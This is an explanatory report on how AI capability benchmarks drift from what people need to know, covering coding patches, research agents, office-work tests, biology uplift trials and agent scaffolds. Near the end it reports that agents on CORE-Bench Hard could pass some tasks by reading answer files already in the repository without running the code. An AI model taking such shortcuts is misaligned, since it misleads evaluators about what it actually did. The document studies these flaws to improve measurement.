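The ability that matters can also change for agentic tasks. When SWE-bench appeared in 2023, repairing a real bug at all was an achievement for a model. Many companies now want to know whether they can add an agent's patch to their product with little or no extra work.

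METR's maintainer review measured this difference. Maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 tasks in scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers could accept each patch or ask for changes, and they didn't know who or what had written it.

Maintainers also disagree with one another, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that these projects had originally accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% got an adjusted rate of 50%.

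Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automatic tests. The adjusted acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the bug or broke other code, which means the hidden tests were too lax. They rejected others that worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. SWE-bench was never meant to measure code quality, so this second part of the gap appeared because people began to want finished patches. Code quality also affects comparisons between models, since GPT-5 was substantially weaker on it than the Anthropic models in the study.

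METR also looked at whether the gap was growing. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. If that difference is real, training has been improving the tested ability faster than the useful one. But the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that led the field when released. The results are therefore good evidence of a gap for these models but only weak evidence that it was widening.

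The agents had one attempt at each task, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR says better prompting might solve many of the quality problems. These results still matter to a company that wants to accept patches without reading them, but they matter less if its programmers will review each patch and send it back with comments.

An earlier METR review used 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff judged the patches. Those tasks averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the new study, so the two reviews don't show a change over time.

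Raghavendra and colleagues built SWE Atlas in response to the same problem. They worry that focusing narrowly on repairs will produce agents that patch code well but neglect its long-term health. In its 284 tasks, agents answer questions about a codebase, write tests or refactor code. Software tests check the refactored code, and a language model then grades it against a list of requirements, such as removing the old version of a function. Every model they analysed would have passed 60–80% of the refactoring tasks if only the software tests had counted. Pass rates on the list of requirements were about 15 to 40 percentage points lower.

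### Research that runs but does not answer the question

Benchmarks of AI research, such as RE-Bench and MLE-Bench, have a similar limitation. An agent tries to improve a fixed measure that software can calculate, such as a model's accuracy. This was a sensible way to test whether agents could do research engineering. But forecasts of very rapid AI progress depend on agents doing entire research projects, which also require choosing hypotheses and recognising when an approach has failed.

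Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. An agent received each paper's research question without its methods or findings. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and separate credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

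The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They repaired crashing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People had to fix only one fault in the scaffold. Nine of the 11 colleagues of the researchers who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the human authors, but gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours after small and unconvincing experiments. Both spent less than half of their budget for model use. An AI reviewer that the agents could consult never recommended acceptance in any round of revision, and it identified many of the faults the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and did not rethink the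 experiments.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions and may have preferred their own approach, but bias alone is unlikely to explain scores this low. Both papers broke the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection without review. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models may do better, and other kinds of research may need less judgement.

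A developer whose safety policy has a threshold for automated AI research therefore can't rely on engineering benchmarks alone, because agents with engineering skill still failed at both projects. A high score is evidence about engineering, and it may be quite relevant if the threshold concerns AI that speeds up human researchers.

### More code, fewer releases

Developers' everyday work shows a similar pattern. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, using public activity and Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They matched each programmer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, then compared how the two programmers' output changed.

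The estimated effects were largest for writing code and shrank at each later stage. These are the estimates for programmers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times (+180%) |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 times |
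| Projects worked on | 1.5 times (+50%) |
| Releases | 1.3 times (+30%) |

In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effects to human bottlenecks. People still review changes and decide what to release, and extra code can't easily replace that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other only to a small degree. To see how strong this limit is, let $X$ be the amount of code and $H$ the amount of human effort, both equal to 1 before the tools arrive. If the two have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), output is

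$$Y=\left(\frac{X^{-3}+H^{-3}}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Raising $X$ to 2.8 while $H$ stays at 1 increases output by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would increase it by only 26%.

This study did not test any model, and it measured software quality only indirectly. Programmers who adopt AI tools may differ from the others in ways the matching didn't account for, and the data leave out most software that companies write for internal use. The results are still a warning for a manager who hopes to release twice as many products. Even a benchmark that measured coding ability perfectly could be a poor guide to releases, because releases also depend on people, whom the benchmark doesn't test.

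### Tests built from paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index come closer to the company's question about a week of office work. For GDPval, OpenAI had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turn their own work into 1,320 tasks covering 44 occupations. A task takes an expert seven hours on average and might require a slide deck or spreadsheet based on several reference files. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

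In the first published results, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases. Later models have probably passed this figure, since the scores of OpenAI's models had been rising roughly linearly. Human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's instructions contain everything the model needs to know, while real workers often have to find out what the task is. When the researchers removed some of this context, the models did worse. GDPval also leaves out tasks that involve communication between people, and the model can't ask questions or revise its work after feedback. The budget in the thought experiment would require the model to do all of these things, as well as find out what the task is.

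The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI systems on projects that clients paid freelancers to do. It has 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. Scale AI reports that the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200. A project counts as automated if human judges consider the system's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

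In the autumn of 2025, the best GDPval result was close to parity with professionals, while the best system on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of the projects. Both tests used tasks from real professional work, and people judged the results. But GDPval concentrates on office documents, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require 3D models, video or sound. An employer who asked whether AI could do "paid work" would have reached opposite conclusions from the two tests, and each would have been right for the kind of work tested.

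Scores on the Remote Labor Index then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) gives the ranking of 10 November 2026:

| Model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
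| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| Gemini Argon 4 | 17.1% |

Some of the rise since launch may come from better scaffolds, because the Center for AI Safety also improved the tools and working loop it gave the models. The best system still falls short of the freelancer on 58.7% of the projects.

The Center for AI Safety also checked whether models failed more often on projects that took people longer, and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with project length. This was because the models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes. METR's time horizons are based on software tasks and rely on longer tasks being harder for a model. A 40-hour horizon on software would therefore not show that a system can do a week's work of any other kind.

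These projects are still easier to hand over than most jobs. Brand and Burnham of Epoch AI (2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*) expect progress on both tests to go along with real usefulness. They add that even high scores would not mean AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

### Does one general ability make drift harmless?

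There is a serious argument that construct drift matters much less than these examples suggest:

1. Models that do better on one test tend to do better on others.
2. A single general factor, which one might call overall capability, explains most of the differences between models.
3. The ability that people now need depends on this factor too.

If all three premises hold, an old exam still predicts the new ability. The company could keep its exam and expect the best scorer to be the best office worker.

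The first premise has good support. Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that even scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with models' general capabilities. Raghavendra and colleagues ran eight models with the same simple scaffold on all three kinds of SWE Atlas task, and their results allow a small check of the second premise. The correlations between the three sets of scores are 0.87, 0.82 and 0.70. A single factor, the first principal component (the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation), accounts for about 87% of the variation.

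That is a large factor, but all three tests involve code, and the sample has only eight models. The share would probably be smaller for a mix of less similar tests. The share also depends on which models are included. Newer models are usually better at nearly everything, so any two abilities will correlate in a sample that spans several years. That correlation may not help someone choose between models released at about the same time.

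A buyer usually compares a few leading models whose scores are close together, and a correlation weakens when the range of scores narrows. If $r$ is the correlation among all models and $u$ is the spread of old-test scores among the buyer's candidates as a fraction of the spread among all models, the correlation among the candidates is

$$r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

If the relationship is linear with the same scatter throughout, a correlation of 0.9 falls to about 0.57 when the candidates' scores have a third of the original spread. The old test still helps rank them, but much less than a correlation of 0.9 suggests.

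A decision about whether one model is good enough poses a further problem, because a correlation contains no information about levels. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) discusses latent factor models, which explain scores on several tests by an ability that nobody observes directly. In a simple version with one factor, the score of model $i$ on test $j$ is

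$$x_{ij}=\mu_j+\lambda_j\,g_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $g_i$ is the model's general ability, $\mu_j$ is the average score on the test, $\lambda_j$ is the effect of general ability on that score, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever is specific to this model on this test. An old exam gives an estimate of $g_i$. Predicting scores on a test of a new ability also requires $\mu$ and $\lambda$ for that test, which we can learn only by running some models on it. Halving every model's score on the new test would not change its correlation with the old exam.

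The specific term $\varepsilon_{ij}$ can also be large for an individual model, even when the general factor is strong. Three of the eight models in the SWE Atlas comparison had almost the same score for writing tests but very different scores for refactoring:

| Model | Writing tests | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5 | 28.7% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.3% | 10.0% |

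The 24-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 70 refactoring tasks. Someone who had seen only the test-writing scores would have expected the three models to refactor about equally well.

An obvious remedy is to measure a few models on the new task and use them to convert old scores into new ones. The Center for AI Safety tried something close to this when it built an AI judge to replace the human judges of the Remote Labor Index. It set the judge's threshold so that the overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human figure of 3.3%. It then applied the judge to two newer models:

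| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it overstated the two newer models' success rates by a factor of two to three, even though it judged the same work as the people did. An exam on a different subject is a more distant substitute, so a conversion based on it could easily be less accurate. Anyone who relies on such a conversion would have to recheck it with each new generation of models.

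The order of models seems to carry over better. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored too close together to rank in Pigott's test of programming tasks, and they are half a point apart on the Remote Labor Index. But they solved nearly two-thirds of the programming tasks and completed only about a fifth of the index's freelance projects. The general factor can help someone draw up a shortlist if the candidates are not too close, but it can't establish that a model is ready for unsupervised work, or that a model with a high score on a written biology exam could guide a novice through a laboratory procedure.

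A very strong general factor would also weaken the case for many existing benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes two long-standing requirements for a set of tests. Convergent validity requires tests of the same ability to correlate with one another. Discriminant validity requires the pattern of correlations to separate one ability from another. If one factor explained nearly all the variation in scores, mathematics tests would correlate almost as strongly with tests of law or medicine as with each other. A mathematics score would then measure general capability and be weak evidence for any claim about mathematical reasoning in particular.

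## Biology: written exams and a laboratory trial

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether it could help an unskilled person do dangerous laboratory work and therefore needs extra safeguards. The model would have to coach a beginner through weeks of practical work, including mistakes that the beginner doesn't notice.

For several years, much of the evidence came from written exams. They were useful for the safety decision while models did badly, since a model without the basic knowledge can't coach anyone. Models now beat human experts on these exams, so the decision depends on the other abilities that coaching requires. The exams don't measure those abilities, which makes this a case of construct drift. A randomized trial has since directly measured how much models help in practice.

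### Two written tests

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Each of the 1,520 biology questions has four answer choices, so guessing gives a score of 25%. The researchers left out the most sensitive knowledge and asked about related or preparatory topics instead. To check whether these questions were a good substitute, they tested two models on 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive. Both models scored about the same as on the public questions.

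GPT-4 scored 81.6% on the biology questions when the test came out. Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the knowledge into a working sequence of steps. The test could therefore give reassurance only about weak models. GPT-4, the best model of the time, was already too strong for that, though it was still 18 points below a perfect score.

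The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the non-profit SecureBio released in 2025, is much closer to practical work. Its questions are about troubleshooting experiments, and many include images. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker must mark all the true ones, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Random guessing succeeds on a four-statement question one time in 16, or about 6%, and less often on questions with more statements. The human experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any source except AI models and colleagues.

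About three dozen leading experts averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. This sounds worse than it is, because one wrong judgement loses the whole question. If a person judges each statement correctly with probability $q$, a question has $k$ statements and the errors are independent, the expected score is

$$s=q^{\,k}$$

With six statements, a score of 22% corresponds to judging about 78% of the statements correctly, and a score of 57% to about 91%.

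In 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists tested on questions in their own specialties. By May 2026 the latest models scored 55% to 61% on the same test. Novices who took it with AI help scored 28%, above the expert average but far below the models alone.

Small differences between published scores may come from using different versions of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, uses only the 107 questions without images from a 279-question version, where the experts' score was 21.1%. The full test that Hindustan Times describes has 322 questions.

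### What developers concluded from the scores

A developer whose model did badly on such tests could argue that the model lacked the necessary knowledge. A high score means only that the developer can no longer rule out the model giving a novice serious help. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 for this reason. Such a precautionary classification puts a model in a higher-risk class without establishing that it belongs there.

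Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 followed this reasoning. Anthropic could not rule out the degree of help that its policy associates with ASL-3, a set of stronger safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards. Besides written tests, Anthropic had run a small trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without Claude. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. Anthropic's trial tested planning on paper and involved no laboratory work.

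When safeguards are easy enough to apply by default, a test helps only if it can justify skipping them. The VCT can't do that for a model that already beats the experts. If such a model's successor scored 70% instead of 57%, the developer would still apply the safeguards. The test is therefore no longer useful for this decision, even though scores could still rise by about 40 points.

### A trial in a real laboratory

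*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

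The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory, with safety training but no instruction in the tasks. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. These initially included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and the group got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before random assignment. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

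Five tasks together modelled the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, set in advance, was completing all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

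The other results were slightly more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% in the internet group (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after they knew that completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, but it makes better use of the data.

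### What the trial rules out

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the predicted 27%, about 21 of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished, but four did. The exact 95% confidence interval for that group's success rate has an upper limit of about 13%, so the trial is strong evidence against the prediction, at least for these models and conditions. A standard calculation from the two groups' counts puts the largest plausible gain from AI at about 7 percentage points, compared with the predicted 15.

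The trial does not rule out a doubling. The forecasters' two figures differ by a factor of 2.25, which lies inside the interval for the ratio. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the internet group's low success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%.

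Whether a doubling matters depends on the decision. The trial shows fairly clearly that a typical novice still can't do this work, because nearly everyone failed with or without AI. But a developer deciding on safeguards also has to consider how many people might try, and a doubling would double the expected number of successes however low the starting rate. In the companion study, Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters linked a hypothetical future finding of a fivefold effect to a twofold rise in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expected other obstacles to offset much of the effect.

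Participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. The trial's success rates therefore don't estimate how many people could carry out the whole procedure on their own.

### Do the exams overstate practical help?

Zhang and colleagues studied how novices performed on written and computer-based tasks with AI models from the same period as the trial. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The trial's estimate for a typical laboratory task was 1.42, with an interval ending at 2.62, just below the start of the other interval. The first ratio compares accuracy and the second compares completion. The written study was also small, with only ten people in the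 group that took most of the exams. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that the models helped much more with exams than with laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that experts write the exam questions, using the right terms and supplying the relevant facts, while a beginner in a laboratory often doesn't know what to ask, and can't tell when an answer is wrong. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells.

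Even on written tasks, models working alone often scored higher than novices using models in the study by Zhang and colleagues. A written test of the model alone therefore measures ability that many users fail to get out of it.

### Was the trial too small and too early?

The opposing view is that the trial tested the models at a stage they have already passed. The best support for this view comes from researchers at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, who reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders, examines the DNA-assembly task, in which participants had to select the right pieces from a supplied set before doing any practical work. This selection requires only sequence analysis, so a language model should be able to help.

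Practical skill was less of a barrier than the original count suggested, and bad advice was more of one. In that count, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials and only 12 completed the task, a success rate of 21% that made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks show that only 29 people used the right pieces with the right method in their last attempt, and 12 successes out of 29 is a rate of 41%.

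The 41% may be too optimistic for everyone else, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. But the distinction matters for forecasting, because better models can remove errors in advice fairly quickly, while a shortage of practical skill might persist. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written requests. They expect a new trial could find a larger effect. However, SecureBio also makes the VCT, so it has some interest in showing that its exams are relevant, and better answers to old requests don't show how many more novices would have finished.

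*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested newer models by giving agents 20 sets of real laboratory records and asking them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to do so. This resembles the gap between exams and practice in the 2025 trial. However, *LabBench* covers research decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and a novice following an established procedure may need less of that kind of judgement.

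The two views are compatible. Written exams probably overstated how much practical help models gave novices in mid-2025, and that help may well have grown since. The trial is good evidence against treating a score above the expert average as proof of practical ability, but it is weak evidence that a model released in late 2026 needs no safeguards.

### How developers combine the evidence

Developers have responded by using several kinds of test at once. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists written virology questions, computational tasks, a trial with human participants, and red-teaming, in which experts probe the model for dangerous help. The US government's CAISI took part in some of the red-teaming. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 again includes written virology tests and human trials.

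*Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from several of these tests:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| VCT | Mythos Preview 57.4%; range across models 40% to 57% |
| Longer virology tasks | 79% to 100% across models |
| Human trial, average score | 27% without a model; 68% with Mythos Preview working as an agent |
| Human trial, critical failures | 4.3 on average with Mythos Preview; 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |
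| Biological sequence modelling | Above the 75th percentile of leading US specialists, but not consistently above the 90th |

The VCT score adds little because Mythos Preview generally matched or only slightly exceeded earlier models on it. The human trial is more informative. It suggests that people made fewer serious errors with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6, but still made some. However, the trial scored written protocols, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone tried to carry one out.

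Anthropic also avoids some repeated work by comparing each new model with its predecessors. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. This shortcut is sensible when a developer releases models every few weeks, but any mistake in assessing the older model carries over to the newer one, and the comparison itself relies on the faster tests.

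According to MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, the company already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. Anthropic therefore now assesses whether a model could replace expert researchers or substantially speed up their work. A study of novices can't establish this, however accurate its measurements. Both the VCT and the laboratory trial have therefore become less relevant to Anthropic's decision, the trial within a year of its publication.

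### Trials take longer than a model generation

An essay by one of the trial's co-authors, published by METR (2026), notes that developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial ran for eight weeks, during which four new leading models came out, and the whole project took a team of four more than a year. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. Anthropic released the system card for Opus 4.6 that same month, but the newest Anthropic model in the trial was Opus 4.1.

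Money is less of an obstacle. The essay puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a separate set of biology questions. Evaluators can rerun a written test on each new model, but it becomes much less useful for ruling out danger once models beat the experts. The author thinks people who can organise a trial well are scarcer than money.

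The essay proposes a trial about every six months. Developers would keep using written tests for each release, and the trials would show how much practical help a given score implies. But a model released just too late for one trial would wait almost six months for the next, which would run for two months. If the analysis took as long as it did the first time, the result would arrive about 14 months after the release. The relationship between scores and practical help may also change in that time, as it did when the Center for AI Safety set an AI judge's threshold on older models and found that the judge overrated newer ones.

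A late result can still be useful if the developer can act on it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten safeguards after release, and METR's author thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so the developer has to decide whether to release them using the evidence available at the time.

The essay also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop. Filters sometimes block scientists with legitimate questions, but using them early gives developers time to reduce those errors. If a closed model already has safeguards, a later trial could justify strengthening them, or relaxing them if there was convincing evidence that the model gives little practical help. The 2025 trial was too small to justify relaxing them,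 and developers are now making decisions about different models from the ones it tested.

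## Scaffolds and tools: the same model with different software around it

Two teams can run the same model on the same tasks, with no leaked answers, and get very different scores. On agentic tasks, the score depends partly on the scaffold (sometimes called a harness), which is the software around the model.

### What a scaffold does

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it can't open a file or run a program, and it keeps nothing from one request to the next. Suppose an agent has to rerun the code behind a published study and report one of the results. The scaffold handles the work roughly like this:

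1. It assembles a prompt from general instructions, the task and a description of the tools the model may use, such as a command line.
2. The model replies with a request for a tool call, for example to run a certain script.
3. The scaffold finds the request in the reply, runs the script and adds the output to a record of the session.
4. It sends the record back to the model, which requests the next call. This loop may repeat hundreds of times.
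5. When the record gets too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold deletes the oldest part or has the model summarise it. This is context management, and it determines what the model can remember.
6. If a request is malformed or a command hangs, the scaffold returns an error, tries again or stops the command.
7. It ends the session when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or cost.

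Let $y_t$ be the model's reply at step $t$, $o_t$ the output of the tool it called, and $c_t$ the text it receives. With $M$ for the model and $H$ for the scaffold,

$$c_t=H(\text{task},\,y_1,o_1,\dots,y_{t-1},o_{t-1})\qquad\qquad y_t=M(c_t)$$

If the scaffold drops an early error message from $c_t$, the next reply and every later one may change. A score therefore measures $M$ and $H$ together.

Published scores are often labeled with only the model's name. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. People read such a number as a fact about the model, a sign of the field's progress, or a forecast of how a deployed agent will do. The forecast can fail if the deployed system differs from the one tested, for example because users run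 the model in a different scaffold.

### CORE-Bench Hard

CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks based on published papers in computer science, social science and medicine. An agent receives a paper's code and data, installs whatever the code needs, runs it and answers questions about the results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes a project to standardise agent testing that includes this benchmark. The team ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. To compare models under equal conditions, they built a standard scaffold for each benchmark, including CORE-Agent for CORE-Bench.

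In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench with the CORE-Agent scaffold, with which no model had scored above 51%. About a week after the team published the score, Nicholas Carlini sent them a new scaffold that used Claude Code, and Opus 4.5 scored 78% with it. The team then checked the failures by hand, corrected the grading and raised the score to 95%, which they announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

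The rise from 42% to 95% has two separate causes:

| Scaffold for Opus 4.5 | Original grading | After manual correction |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 19 of 45 (42%) | no published figure |
| Claude Code | 35 of 45 (78%) | 42 of 44 (95%) |

With the original grading, changing the scaffold let the model solve 16 more tasks, a gain of 36 points. That difference is nearly four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it, even though each scaffold was run only once.

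Correcting the grading added the other 18 points. Some answers had failed because of tiny rounding differences, and others because the question allowed more than one reasonable reading. The team says it regraded eight tasks as correct and dropped one whose data had disappeared from the web. Those changes should give 43 passes, but a score of 95.5% implies 42. The difference may be because one of the affected tasks had already counted as a pass.

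CORE-Agent might also have gained from better grading. If its answers to all eight tasks deserved a pass, its corrected score would be 27 of 44, or 61%. If none did, the score would be 19 of 44, or 43%. The scaffold therefore accounted for between 34 and 52 points on the corrected test, assuming no other grading errors affected CORE-Agent's score.

Anyone who relied on the leaderboard would have thought the test was about half solved, when a product already on sale could solve nearly all of it. The team had planned to open a second, private set of papers once an agent passed 80%, and with results from CORE-Agent alone, it would have kept waiting.

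The choice of scaffold also affected which model looked best. The leaderboard's *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* pages have four models in common. For CORE-Agent, the table gives the better of two reasoning settings:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
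| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |

Opus 4.1 is first in the CORE-Agent column and last in the Claude Code column. It solved only four fewer tasks in Claude Code, and changing the reasoning setting in CORE-Agent moved its score by the same amount, so Claude Code may not have been worse for it. But a buyer using the CORE-Agent column would have chosen Opus 4.1, whose run cost $412 according to the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code solved 12 more tasks than that run for $87.

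The same table would have misled someone tracking progress. When both models used CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scored 9 points lower than Opus 4.1, but when both used Claude Code, it scored 36 points higher.

### Corrected tasks and unfamiliar fields

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, re-examined CORE-Bench Hard by reading the records of successful runs as well as failed ones. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. A typical shortcut was a file in the repository that already contained the answer, so an agent could read it without running the study's code. Opus 4.5's 95% score may therefore include tasks it did not actually do.

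They fixed or removed these tasks and added ten new ones, which gave a 39-task version called v1.1. The best agent scored 100% on it and the next four 97.4%, so the claim that agents can do this kind of work survived the repair. Three models ran in several scaffolds:

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Its maker's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
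| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

Opus 4.5 now gains only 8 points, or three tasks, from Claude Code. This gain isn't directly comparable to the earlier 36 points because the tasks, grading and reasoning settings all differ. Reasoning settings also vary within the table, but GPT-5.4 had the same setting in CORE-Agent and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and it solved 20 tasks in one and 37 in the other.

CORE-Agent isn't simply a bad scaffold, since Opus 4.6 got everything right in it. One way to describe the results is to write the score of model $m$ in scaffold $h$ as

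$$s_{mh}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_h+\gamma_{mh}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ the model's contribution, $\beta_h$ the scaffold's, and $\gamma_{mh}$ whatever is due to that particular pairing. If every $\gamma$ were zero, any scaffold would put the models in the same order with the same gaps between them. But going from OpenCode to CORE-Agent adds 18 points for Opus 4.6 and takes 33 from GPT-5.4. No single value of $\beta$ for each scaffold can produce both changes.

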